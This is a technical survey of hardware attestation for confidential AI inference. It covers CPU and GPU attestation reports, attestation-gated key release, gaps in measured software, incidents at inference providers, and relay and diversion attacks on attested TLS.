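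Intel's verification library can return eleven results for a quote. One is an unqualified "OK", and three are final failures, including an invalid signature and a revoked platform. The other seven leave the decision to the user, for instance when the platform lacks a security patch or has a risky hardware setting. The library can also return a recommendation to relaunch the VM if the operator has patched the platform since the VM started. An attacker may have exploited the old flaw in the meantime, so the user has to decide whether to replace any secrets the VM already holds. The library reports expired verification data in a separate field rather than as an error, so a program that reads only the main result could rely on an outdated revocation list.

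On AMD machines with SEV-SNP, a security processor inside the CPU measures the VM's initial contents and signs the report with a key specific to that chip. The report has a field for the VM's own data but no equivalent of Intel's runtime registers. On Google Cloud, the AMD report covers the hardware and firmware environment, while a software module that Google manages records the boot loader and the kernel. Users who don't want to trust Google cannot rely on that module and need a VM whose launch measurement includes the kernel.

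### Software that starts after launch

Even then, a launch measurement does not cover programs that the operator starts later. Many companies package their programs in containers and use Kubernetes to distribute them among machines. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a setup in which a whole Kubernetes machine is one confidential VM. Two groups of containers on that machine produce identical attestation reports even when they run different programs. If a key service checked only the launch measurement, any program on the machine could obtain any other program's keys.

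One remedy is to have trusted code in the VM measure each program as it starts. On Intel machines that code can add the measurement to RTMR3, and on either type of CPU it can put a hash in the report data. This works only if the launch measurements cover the code that does the measuring. Otherwise an attacker could replace that code with a version that records a harmless program but runs a different one.

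*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built along these lines for Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H200, a Hopper GPU. It is designed to protect against Kubernetes administrators, who can open a command line with full privileges inside a running confidential VM. A module in the VM's kernel hashes the running AI program, signs the hash and sends it to an attestation service that runs in its own TEE. Only a program with an approved hash receives decryption keys. The kernel also refuses requests to dump the VM's memory, so an administrator inside the VM should find neither the keys nor the program's data. The user has to trust the kernel module and the attestation service in addition to the other software.

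### Combining the two halves

A verifier needs both the VM's quote and the GPU's attestation report, because the GPU's protection depends on a sound VM and a valid quote doesn't show whether the GPU is in confidential mode. Verifiers usually collect both with the same nonce and accept the machine only if both pass. The nonce shows that both pieces of evidence are fresh, but not that they come from the machine that answers.

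Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, performs the combined check for up to eight GPUs per request. It verifies the TDX quote and forwards the GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS returns a signed, machine-readable token with an overall verdict and details for each GPU. Intel checks the token's signature and includes it in its own token. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay.

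The format of such combined verdicts is not yet standardized. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a format for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), reached a second revision in July 2026.

### Local and remote verifiers

NRAS takes the GPU evidence, finds the reference values, makes the revocation queries and returns the verdict. NVIDIA runs the service in a separate TEE. One of its error codes refers to a "Nitro" attestation document, which suggests that the service uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. NVIDIA collects the requester's IP address and the GPU's unique identity. The service currently works without an account key, but NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* says production users will need one.

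A local verifier makes the same comparisons on a machine that the customer controls. It can run inside the confidential VM, which is useful when a program must check its own GPU before using it. A remote user has less reason to trust the result, because whoever controls the VM could install a verifier that always approves. The user can rely on the result only if the CPU's measurements cover the verifier program. To avoid this problem, the user can have the VM collect the evidence and then check it on their own computer. Google's attestation tool can collect and check evidence in separate steps.

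NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates remote verification "highest" for security and local verification "high". That ranking makes sense for customers who would maintain their own verifier badly, since NVIDIA keeps its service up to date. A user who wants to depend on fewer parties could just as well reverse it, because local verification relies on one fewer online service working correctly.

The same comparison lists local verification as having "zero network dependencies after setup" but rates its network dependency as medium. The medium rating is more accurate because, according to Intel, a local verifier needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. Each revocation query also contains the certificate's identifier, so NVIDIA can still learn which GPU someone is checking.

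For networks without internet access, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as an on-premises verifier that stores copies of the reference values and revocation data. Like Intel's 30-day cache, a stored copy can miss a recent revocation. NVIDIA still controls the device certificates and reference values in all three options.

### Releasing keys only after a good verdict

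A verdict protects nothing unless some action depends on it. In attestation-gated key release, that action is handing over a decryption key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure for a developer whose model runs on a customer's hardware:

1. The developer builds and signs an image of the VM, encrypts the model's weights, and gives the decryption key and a release policy to a key management service.
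2. The operator turns on confidential mode and launches the VM from that image.
3. The verifier issues a nonce, and software in the VM collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the VM's own software.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the policy.
5. If everything passes, the key broker sends the key to the VM over an encrypted channel.
6. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

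The operator stores and copies the encrypted weights but never has the key. The policy can cover startup options as well as the program. In Confidential AI's design, a container with the approved program but different options gets no key, because an option could make the program read or write files in the wrong place.

In the Kubernetes version, NVIDIA adds the container image and the VM's runtime policy to the evidence. The runtime policy is a fixed list of commands that the VM accepts from outside. It can block an administrator from opening a command line in the VM, the attack that worried Schambach and colleagues. Trustee, the open-source key broker that NVIDIA recommends, sends GPU evidence to NRAS unless the customer configures it differently, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*.

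NVIDIA also tells operators to test whether the system rejects unsafe configurations and actions. *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists trials with a modified VM image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired verification data and an attempt to open a command line, and the system must block each of these. The tests matter because a verifier that approves everything gives the same results as a working one until it receives bad evidence.

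### One check from start to finish

Suppose a user wants to send a confidential question to a server that runs an open model on one H100 with an Intel CPU. The weights are public, so there is no key to protect, but the user should send the question only after the checks succeed.

The user generates a 32-byte nonce and sends it to the server. Software in the VM passes the nonce to the GPU and requests a report. It then creates a key pair for the conversation, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and puts the hash in the report data of a TDX quote. At startup, the VM recorded the hashes of the serving program and the model's weights in RTMR3. The server returns the quote, the log of RTMR3 entries, the public key, the GPU report and the GPU's certificates.

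The user obtains everything else from sources other than the server. Intel supplies the data for checking the quote, and NVIDIA supplies the reference values and revocation status. The publishers of the VM image, the serving program and the model supply the expected hashes. If the user accepted those hashes from the server, a dishonest operator could send ones that matched whatever the machine was running.

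| Item returned | Check | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the quote | It leads to Intel's root through certificates that Intel has not revoked | The quote is forged or altered, or Intel no longer trusts the CPU |
| Platform version in the quote | Intel's current data lists it as up to date | The CPU may have a known vulnerability |
| MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 | They equal the published values for the VM image | The VM started with different firmware, a different kernel or different settings |
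| RTMR3 and its log | The log reproduces the register and contains the expected hashes | A different program or model is running, or the log is incomplete |
| Report data and public key | The field equals the hash of the nonce and the key | The quote is old, or the key belongs to someone else |
| GPU certificates | All five are present and lead to NVIDIA's root, and NVIDIA has revoked none | The GPU is not genuine, or NVIDIA has withdrawn its trust |
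| Signature and firmware identifier in the GPU report | They match the attestation certificate | Someone altered the report, or its key belongs to other firmware |
| Nonce in the GPU report | It equals the one the user sent | The report is old |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | NVIDIA has a validly signed reference file for each | The user has nothing reliable to compare |
| Measurement records | They match the reference values | The GPU has different firmware or is in a different mode |

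If every check passes, the user encrypts the question with the public key and sends it. The user must still trust the program to handle the question as its publisher promises.

If one measurement record contains an unexpected hash and everything else passes, tampering is a possible explanation but not the most likely one, because the GPU's secure boot rejects firmware without NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* suggests that the driver or VBIOS version may be unsupported, or that the GPU may be in the unprotected DevTools mode. An operator could also have installed an older VBIOS that has a known flaw but was signed by NVIDIA.

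Software faults can produce the same result. Google Cloud warns that its GPUs sometimes report a mismatch at record 9, which clears after fully stopping and restarting the VM but not after an ordinary reboot. The user cannot use the hash to tell these cases apart, and so should withhold the question in all of them. If the mismatch persists in production mode with supported versions, NVIDIA advises replacing the machine.

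A revoked certificate is more serious, even if every other check passes. Suppose NVIDIA has revoked the GPU's device identity certificate because someone extracted the chip's key. An attacker with that key can certify any attestation key and use it to sign a report with the right nonce and 64 matching hashes. The matching measurements are then no evidence of the GPU's actual state, and restarting or updating the GPU will not help. NVIDIA tells users to stop using such a device and replace it.

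A revoked certificate is easier to remedy if it belongs to a reference file, because it means NVIDIA has withdrawn a version of the driver or the VBIOS and the operator can install another. NVIDIA's verifiers also show a separate warning when the reason for revocation is "CERT_HOLD". In the general standard for certificates, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift, so the user has to decide in advance whether to wait or refuse. The user also has to decide in advance how to handle an "unknown" status or a revocation service that does not answer. The host can block the query, so a user who treats no answer as approval makes it easy for the operator to hide a revocation.

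## What measured software does and does not prove

A user whose checks have all passed knows that the machine loaded files with certain hashes. To know that the machine will answer the question and keep no copy of it, the user also needs premise 2, that the measured software is the software the user expects, and premise 3, that this software does what its publisher promises.

Discussions of attestation often confuse four properties. Code identity means that the loaded files match the published hashes, which a measurement shows. Integrity while running means that nobody has changed the program since it was loaded. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the program's memory, which hardware isolation is meant to ensure. Good behavior means that the program does nothing with the prompt that the user would object to, such as logging it, and no part of the hardware tests for this.

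*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines a measurement as a hash of the initial code and configuration, so a valid report is evidence of what the operator launched. If an attacker later exploits a bug to run other code in the same memory, the launch measurement stays the same. Even specialists blur the difference between launched code and running code. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, for example, describes attestation as proof that a TEE is running the expected code.

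### How a hash becomes informative

A hash isn't readable, so someone has to connect it to code that people can examine. Usually the publisher releases the source code, and anyone can compile it and hash the result. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because the compiler records the time or the build downloads the newest version of a library. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security audit of the system Meta uses to run AI features on WhatsApp messages, which is built on AMD confidential VMs and NVIDIA GPUs. Meta had made progress toward letting outsiders reproduce its VM images, but they could not yet fully reproduce them.

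For companies that keep their source secret, *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes compiling the program inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the compiled program. A second TEE runs automated checks on the same source and signs the result. The user then learns that the running program came from source that passed the checks, without seeing the source or the program. Imamura tested the idea on Intel SGX, an older kind of CPU TEE, with a scanner that looks for security problems in Python code. A clean result from such a general scanner would not rule out deliberate logging of prompts, which can be done with ordinary code.

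Even with reproducible builds, a provider can target a single customer by running a modified version, with its own reference values, for that customer and the published version for most others. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list of released hashes that the publisher can add to but cannot quietly delete from. If clients accept only hashes on the list, the modified version's hash has to appear there too, where everyone can see it. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that rechecks providers' attestations every day, reports that the inference company NEAR AI records each change to its approved configuration on a public blockchain.

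Someone still has to review the measured code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports only one professional audit of the software behind several such services, a 2025 review of dstack, the open-source framework on which NEAR AI and Phala build. Volunteers do most of the other reviewing. Four of their reviews, including Miller's, covered code that contained a flaw in the encryption of the inference service Venice, but all four missed it.

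### Layers outside the measurements

Two audits found inputs that could change a system's behavior without changing its measurements. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, traced a prompt through Venice, for which he had written an encryption program. Venice passes the encrypted prompt to a gateway that Phala runs in an Intel TDX machine. The gateway decrypts the prompt and forwards it to a router and then to a GPU server.

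| Layer | What the audit found | What the gap could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the VM's hardware (ACPI tables) | WhatsApp's measurement did not include it | The host invents a device that can read protected memory |
| Environment variables | WhatsApp loaded these settings after the measurement | An insider makes the server load a malicious library |
| Remote login | Venice's attestation does not show whether the gateway contains an administrator's SSH key | The key's owner logs in with full privileges |
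| Gateway program | The gateway builds its code at boot, with the help of a stored cache | The running code differs from the published source |
| Serving software and weights | Both lie outside Venice's measured claims | The operator runs a different engine or model |

In each case the report would still pass verification, because the hash does not cover the altered item. Meta closed the first gap with a boot loader that checks signatures on the hardware tables, and the second by rejecting dangerous variables and unusual characters. Before launch, it fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four, leaving eight minor ones unfixed. Bednar also found that Phala's gateway records whether the next machine passed attestation, but does not block requests on Venice's route when that check fails.

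Where encryption ends matters as much as which files are measured. In the largest theft that Dragos reported in November 2026, the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) explains that the thief was therefore copying traffic where it first arrived. A TEE around the model alone would not have protected those prompts. Miller says that one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference, and that its breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

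### Serving a cheaper model

Model weights are usually separate from the serving program, and a launch measurement of the program may not cover them. Suppose a provider sells access to the 397-billion-weight Qwen model, and the measurements include only the program. The operator could replace the weights with a compressed copy that uses half a byte per weight, which would shrink them from about 397 GB to 199 GB and free some of the GPUs. The CPU's measurements would not change, and neither would the GPU's, which cover only firmware and settings. The model's answers would be weak evidence of the swap, because a well-compressed model often gives nearly the same answers as the original.

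Kang and his colleagues audited six TEE-based inference systems and identified nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, verification passed even though the model was wrong or the generation settings were unchecked.

The system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) checks the model files with a short program that runs before the inference engine. The attested container image holds the expected hashes of the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. The program hashes the downloaded files and lets the engine load them only if the hashes match. The attestation also covers the container's startup commands and attached folders, so the operator cannot skip the check by starting the engine another way.

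A measured disk image does the same for a whole disk. Linux's dm-verity divides the disk into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It packs 128 of these hashes into a new block, hashes that block, and repeats until one root hash remains. For 397 GB of weights, there are about 97 million data blocks and four levels of hash blocks above them. The launch measurement needs to include only the root hash. When the VM reads a block, it computes at most five hashes to check that block against the root, so it can detect a change without first reading the whole disk.

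These methods establish which file the server loaded. For an open model, the user can compare the file's hash with the hash of the developer's release. If the weights are secret, the hash shows only that the provider is using the same file as before. Neither comparison reveals whether someone trained a hidden behavior into the model.

### Valid reports and leaked prompts

A serving program can pass attestation even if it sends a copy of every prompt to a log server in another country, as long as its publisher lists its hash. The firewall and encrypted links don't prevent this, even when they work as designed, because the program must be allowed to read the prompt and use the network to reply. Phala warns customers in its documentation that a TEE constrains execution but not storage, and that zero retention depends on the provider's contract or policy.

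Attestation helps an investigator because it identifies the code and settings to examine. Bednar found that the measured settings for Venice's gateway permit public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests. A provider without attestation could change such settings between the audit and the next prompt without leaving a trace.

A change after boot is harder to catch. Suppose a client checks a server and an administrator then replaces its container. If the launch measurement covers only the VM image, it will not change. If trusted code in the VM records the new container in RTMR3, the register's value changes and the next quote reveals the swap, but a client that still relies on the earlier quote won't detect it. It is safer to include the list of permitted containers in the attestation and have the VM refuse all others.

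Phala's customers suffered a similar attack in 2026. An attacker used a flaw in Phala's cloud interface to add a script to the customers' confidential VMs that ran before their own programs. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) warns that the script may have read environment variables after the VMs decrypted them, and advises customers to replace any secrets stored there. According to Phala's timeline, the first unauthorized change came at 22:26 on May 31, and the company found out at 14:47 the next day, when a customer reported something odd. Attestation can shorten such a delay only if someone keeps requesting new quotes and comparing them with the expected values.

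Bugs in the inference engine can expose one user's data to another even if nobody has tampered with the software. The TEE's boundary surrounds the whole server, so it does not separate customers whose requests share a batch or a cache. Suppose Alice's medical question leaves 1,000 tokens' worth of keys and values in a buffer, and the engine reuses the buffer for Bob's 200-token question. If the engine fails to reset the recorded length, Bob's answer can draw on the remaining 800 of Alice's entries. Kang points out that memory safety does not prevent this, since every read can be at a valid address.

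A bug in measured software can also let in an outsider. In November 2026 an attacker exploited SGLang, the open-source inference engine on NEAR AI's servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. According to Miller, SGLang's function for updating weights can turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR AI had never set the password meant to guard it. A second bug, in the company's own proxy, let an outside request through. The configuration was public, and Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every image since July. It noted the missing password in August but overlooked the dangerous function and the flaw in the proxy. The code's identity was therefore correct throughout, and the attack did not require the host to break the hardware's isolation.

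### Apple's images and Cohere's plan

Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders inspect its software. It records every production build of Private Cloud Compute in a transparency log. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, users' devices communicate only with machines whose measurements match the log. In its 2024 announcement, reposted on the ComputerBase forum, Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it or once an update is available, whichever is sooner.

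Apple promises to publish finished binaries, so researchers can examine the same bytes that run. They don't need a reproducible build to match those bytes to a hash, though machine code is slower to read than source. Because Apple has 90 days to publish, a logged release may handle requests for almost three months before outsiders can inspect it. The log would preserve evidence of a bad release during that time but would not stop it.

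Apple has made the same commitment for its machines at Google and offers researchers access to live machines there in a research mode. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host's software for outsiders to check. Apple assumes that some bugs will survive inspection, so a separate process handles the first network data of each request, the system replaces shared inference software after a short time, and a different confidential VM holds the attested keys. These measures would have given an intruder like the one at NEAR AI less to attack and less time to do it.

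Ernst & Young also conducted a conventional audit of Apple's controls over setting up Private Cloud Compute (Apple, 2026). The audit covered May 2025 to April 2026, before the expansion to Google's cloud.

When Cohere launched confidential inference in September 2026, it planned to open its full serving stack but had not yet done so. Kerner reports that the company registers its reference values with Intel Trust Authority, so that Intel can confirm at boot that a confidential VM matches the approved configuration. A match does not show how the software handles prompts. Auditors could check an open stack for prompt logging, but they would also need a way to tie the source to the registered hashes. Because each customer has a separate deployment, a public log of those hashes would be especially useful for showing that no customer had received a special version.

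### Proving what the program can do

Human auditors can miss things, as the reviews of NEAR AI and Venice show, and testing covers only the cases someone thinks to try. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property in every execution the proof's model covers. Kang's project, Confine, applies this to zero data retention in two ways.

Verity, a service that Kang's group designed to be verified, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights. The proofs establish that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the client who sent the request. This rules out the leak from Alice to Bob. The proofs also cover how Verity creates worker processes and reuses private memory.

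Bastion proves properties of an existing engine, llama2.c, without modifying it. llama2.c is a compact C program for running Llama 2 models. The proof covers the compiled executable, so it does not depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. It shows that the program cannot create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program. This holds for any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout, including malicious ones. The proof does not show that the model's answers are correct, nor does it cover the program at the other end of the pipe, which needs separate assurance.

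Both designs assume that the hardware isolates the program, that attestation correctly identifies the program and ties its communication key to the report, and that the client checks this evidence before sending anything. A proof about an approved program does not protect a user who is connected to a different program.

The main drawbacks are limited scale and a limited choice of software. The Qwen model in NVIDIA's benchmark has more than 600 times as many weights as Verity's model. An operator who wants Verity's guarantees has to switch to an engine written for proof. Bastion doesn't require that change, but it proves less. Commercial services mostly run large engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which serve many users at once and constantly gain new features. The version of SGLang that NEAR AI was running could not have passed a proof like Bastion's, because one of its functions could execute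 code received over the network.

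## Tying the report to the machine that answers

A program backed by a proof protects users only if their prompts reach it. Premise 4, that the report belongs to the machine that answers, can be false even when every signature is valid and every measurement matches.

On a server with several GPUs, three links have to hold:

- GPU to VM: the GPU that signed the report is the one to which the VM sends its data.
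- VM to connection: the VM that appears in the quote holds the keys that decrypt the user's messages.
- GPU to GPU: data that one GPU sends over NVLink reaches only the same tenant's other GPUs.

### From the GPU to the confidential VM

The CPU and the GPU sign separate documents with unrelated keys, and the GPU's report does not identify a VM or a CPU. Suppose a user sends a nonce to a server in Frankfurt and gets back a TDX quote and a GPU report that both include it. The nonce is not secret, so the operator could have forwarded it to a genuine H100 in Singapore and returned that GPU's report. The shared nonce therefore proves that both documents are fresh, but not that they came from the same machine.

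The SPDM session ties the VM to a genuine GPU once the VM has checked the GPU's certificate. But the remote user takes no part in that handshake, so they have to learn its outcome from the VM.

One way to close this gap is to have measured software in the VM request the GPU's report over its own session, verify it, and include its hash in the CPU's quote:

report data = hash(nonce ‖ public key ‖ hash of the GPU report)

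A quote with this value shows that approved software in this VM accepted that particular GPU. In the earlier example with one H100, the quote and the GPU report shared only the nonce, so the user depended on the VM's software to query the right GPU and reject a wrong one.

This repair assumes that the CPU's measurements cover the program that collects the report and the CPU's signing key is secret. Someone who has extracted such a key can forge a quote for a VM that does not exist and attach a report from any real GPU. TEE.fail demonstrated this attack with a borrowed GPU.

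TDISP would assign this job to the CPU's security manager. The user would then have to trust that component, and the signed evidence would still have to include its result.

Most of the public work since late 2025 has gone into TDISP, into a common format for combined verdicts, and into NVIDIA's plan to attest a whole Vera Rubin rack as one system. None of this adds a VM's identity to a Hopper or Blackwell GPU's report. Intel Trust Authority's combined token also relies on the software in the VM, because it shows that one request contained valid evidence from a CPU and a GPU, not that the two are in the same machine.

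### Attested TLS and diversion

Users normally reach a server over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In the TLS handshake, the client and server exchange the public values gˣ and gʸ, and both compute the shared secret gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot work out. The server then sends a certificate containing its name and public key, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. Attested TLS adds hardware evidence to this exchange, so the client also learns what software the server is running.

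A group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden has found two kinds of failure in such protocols. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes diversion, in which an attacker redirects a client's connection to any server in the world that runs the same program in a TEE. Intel's RA-TLS allows this, and so does TLS-a, a proposal made at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes TLS. Both send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client learns which program answers but not whose machine it runs on.

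Diverting a connection to another TEE running the same program doesn't expose the prompt as long as every such TEE is sound, because the prompt still reaches a protected copy of the right program. But a single compromised TEE could receive connections meant for all the others. For example, an attacker with one server in a private workshop could take their time opening it, without ever entering the provider's data center.

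Sardar (2025) had earlier checked a version of RA-TLS and the IETF proposal against 11 security goals. RA-TLS met four and the IETF proposal met five. Both protected the evidence from alteration and kept the keys secret, but failed every test of server authentication and of binding the evidence to the connection.

The simplest fix is to keep the server's ordinary certificate and check it alongside the evidence. This assumes the certificate's private key stays inside the provider's genuine VMs. Apple's ledger of the hardware in its fleet serves a similar purpose, since a chip missing from the ledger should not be trusted even if its report is valid.

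*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organization owns the machine. It argues that diversion matters only if the connection ends at a machine that someone can physically attack, so it is enough to show that the machine belongs to an organization that prevents such attacks. This is reasonable for a user who fears outsiders, but much less useful to one who fears the operator, because the proof depends on trusting the operator to guard its own machines.

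### Seven ways to bind the evidence

In a relay, the evidence comes from the genuine machine but the client's encrypted channel ends at the attacker's. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for relays in protocols that produce the evidence during the handshake. They started from a model in which they had already fixed diversion, and tested seven values that a VM could put in its report data:

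| Value in the report data | Where it is used |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS handshake | Meta's system for WhatsApp, originally |
| Separate attestation nonce from the client | |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | |
| Server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
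| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft |

None of them prevented a relay. If the report data contains only the client's random number (nonce), the attacker can forward it to a genuine machine and return that machine's evidence to the client. The GPU's report has the same weakness because only a nonce ties it to a request.

Including the server's public key in the report makes the attack much harder, because the attacker needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. Most of the affected products rely on this method, as did the earlier H100 example.

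The researchers call a binding proper if *s* = *t* whenever a client accepts a piece of evidence on a connection with secret *s* and a server issued that evidence on a connection with secret *t*. They distinguish three levels by which secret must match: gˣʸ at level 1, the secret that encrypts the client's last handshake message at level 2, and the secret that encrypts the client's data, including the prompt, at level 3. Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1.

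They conclude that evidence produced during the handshake can reach level 2 at most. The obstacle is the order of events:

data secret = f(gˣʸ, all handshake messages up to the server's last one)

The evidence is one of those messages, so to bind it to the data secret, the VM would have to include in the evidence a value that depends on the evidence itself.

### How serious the relay is

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists this flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both Intel and AMD machines. It states that the attacker must first extract the VM's temporary TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in the processor's speculative execution. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as local and highly complex.

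The research shows that a valid attestation report doesn't help the client once the server's private key has leaked, although many people would expect it to. It doesn't show that attested TLS is worse than ordinary TLS, because an attacker who steals an ordinary web server's private key can also impersonate that server. *TEE Anchor* counts designs that bind the server's certificate as robust, while Sardar's group counts them as broken. The disagreement is mostly about whether a key can leave a sealed VM.

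*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker can obtain the TLS private key even without physical access. Software in the VM usually generates the key, and a valid quote does not show that it was generated securely. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signaling success. A VM restored from an old copy might also generate the same key twice. Both routes are plausible, but the paper does not show that the AMD fault compromised any particular attested TLS system.

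They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because the score of 7.5 is higher than those of several published hardware attacks. The scores are a poor basis for that ranking. Two of the physical attacks in their comparison have no score because nobody assigned them a CVE number.

### What the vendors did

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. In a post called *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI acknowledged the finding and said that Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the consortium's prototype were also affected. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic later announced a redesign of Cocos AI's protocol that reaches level 2.

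In August 2026 Cocos AI published two more advisories, each with a severity of 9.1. One concerned a verifier that could accept an AMD report with empty report data. This simple programming error removes the binding, whichever of the seven values the designers chose.

The consortium archived its prototype in July 2026. Privasys, another vendor, published a series of advisories in early September and moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. A month later OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) listed a critical error in how Privasys's enclave-os-virtual validates the origin of a connection. The affected versions include builds for Intel TDX machines with GPUs, the kind that serve AI models.

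Meta changed its design from using the client's random number to using the attestation nonce and public key. A relay attack now requires a stolen key, whereas before it required only forwarding messages. In September, Sardar and his co-authors still considered both Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), published later that month, implies that version 1.16.0 contains a fix.

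Trail of Bits missed the relay attack when it audited WhatsApp's system. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) point out in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that the auditors did not use formal methods.

The confidential computing company Anjuna replied that the flaw lies in one way of building a connection, not in the hardware. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, is right about that, since the researchers assume sound hardware. He recommends attesting each TEE first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret. He argues that an impostor with identical software would never receive the secret because it could not attest.

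That last step overlooks the possibility of a second genuine TEE with identical software, which would have the same measurements and pass. Whoever releases the secret must therefore also check which machine the request comes from. The secret also has to reach the right VM, and if the sender encrypts it with a public key from the report data, the method again depends on the matching private key. Anjuna's method suits companies that connect their own machines, but it is awkward for a public chat service, whose users share no secret with the server before they connect.

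### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar's group favors fixing this by producing the evidence after the handshake, when both sides have the secrets that protect their data. The VM derives a value from its connection's secrets and includes it in the evidence. The client derives the value independently and checks that it matches the one in the evidence.

Suppose an attacker sits between a client and a genuine VM. The client's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the VM have different secrets, so the values derived from them also differ, say 81 and 34. The VM's evidence contains 34 rather than the client's 81, so the client stops before sending its prompt. Stealing the VM's TLS key doesn't help the attacker, because the VM still signs only the value for its own connection.

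This assumes that the connection ends inside the VM and that the measured software never puts a value supplied by an outsider into its report data. It does not prevent diversion, so the client also needs to check the server's identity.

Many services place a gateway in front of their GPU servers. The client's evidence then covers only the connection to the gateway, so the gateway has to make the same check on the next machine and refuse to forward the prompt if the check fails. Bednar found that Phala's gateway did not refuse to forward prompts on Venice's route when the check failed.

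The IETF has set up the SEAT working group to standardize attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires ordinary server authentication, which addresses diversion. It forbids changes to existing TLS messages or key derivation and calls for formal analysis while the group writes the specification.

One of two competing proposals produces evidence during the handshake and adds a later round for repeated checks. The other, described in FOSDEM's *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, uses exported authenticators, an existing method for proving an identity over a TLS connection that is already open. Sardar co-wrote the second proposal, so he is not neutral. He argues that long connections need repeated attestation anyway, so evidence during the handshake only adds complexity. A client that needs just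 one check can make it immediately after the handshake, before sending anything.

In March 2026 his group knew of no attacks on attestation after the handshake, though that doesn't prove none exist. According to the IETF's list of its drafts, the working group had adopted only a document on use cases by late September, and both protocol proposals were still individual submissions. Vendors that switch now are therefore choosing a design before there is a standard.

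*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TLSLatch, a system that protects existing services without changing their programs, certificates or TLS libraries. TLSLatch attests that the server's value gʸ originated inside the confidential VM, and holds back outgoing traffic until this check succeeds. Because gʸ is new for each connection, a stolen long-term key is not enough to impersonate the server. The design still assumes that the secret number *y* stays in the VM.

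### From one GPU to the next

A user can have a secure connection to the right VM and still not know where its GPUs send data. On a B300 server, eight GPUs share two NVSwitch chips. Host software called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs among tenants and programs the switches' routes before a tenant's VM starts. On the server that Yin and Wang tested, Fabric Manager offered 15 fixed groups: all eight GPUs, two groups of four, four pairs, and eight single GPUs.

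A tenant with several GPUs can verify the VM's quote, each GPU's attestation report, confidential mode and ready state, and the health and layout of NVLink as they appear from inside the VM. Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, found no way for the tenant to verify which version of Fabric Manager ran, how the operator had configured it, or which routes it had written to the switches. Altering Fabric Manager would not change any of the tenant's attestation reports.

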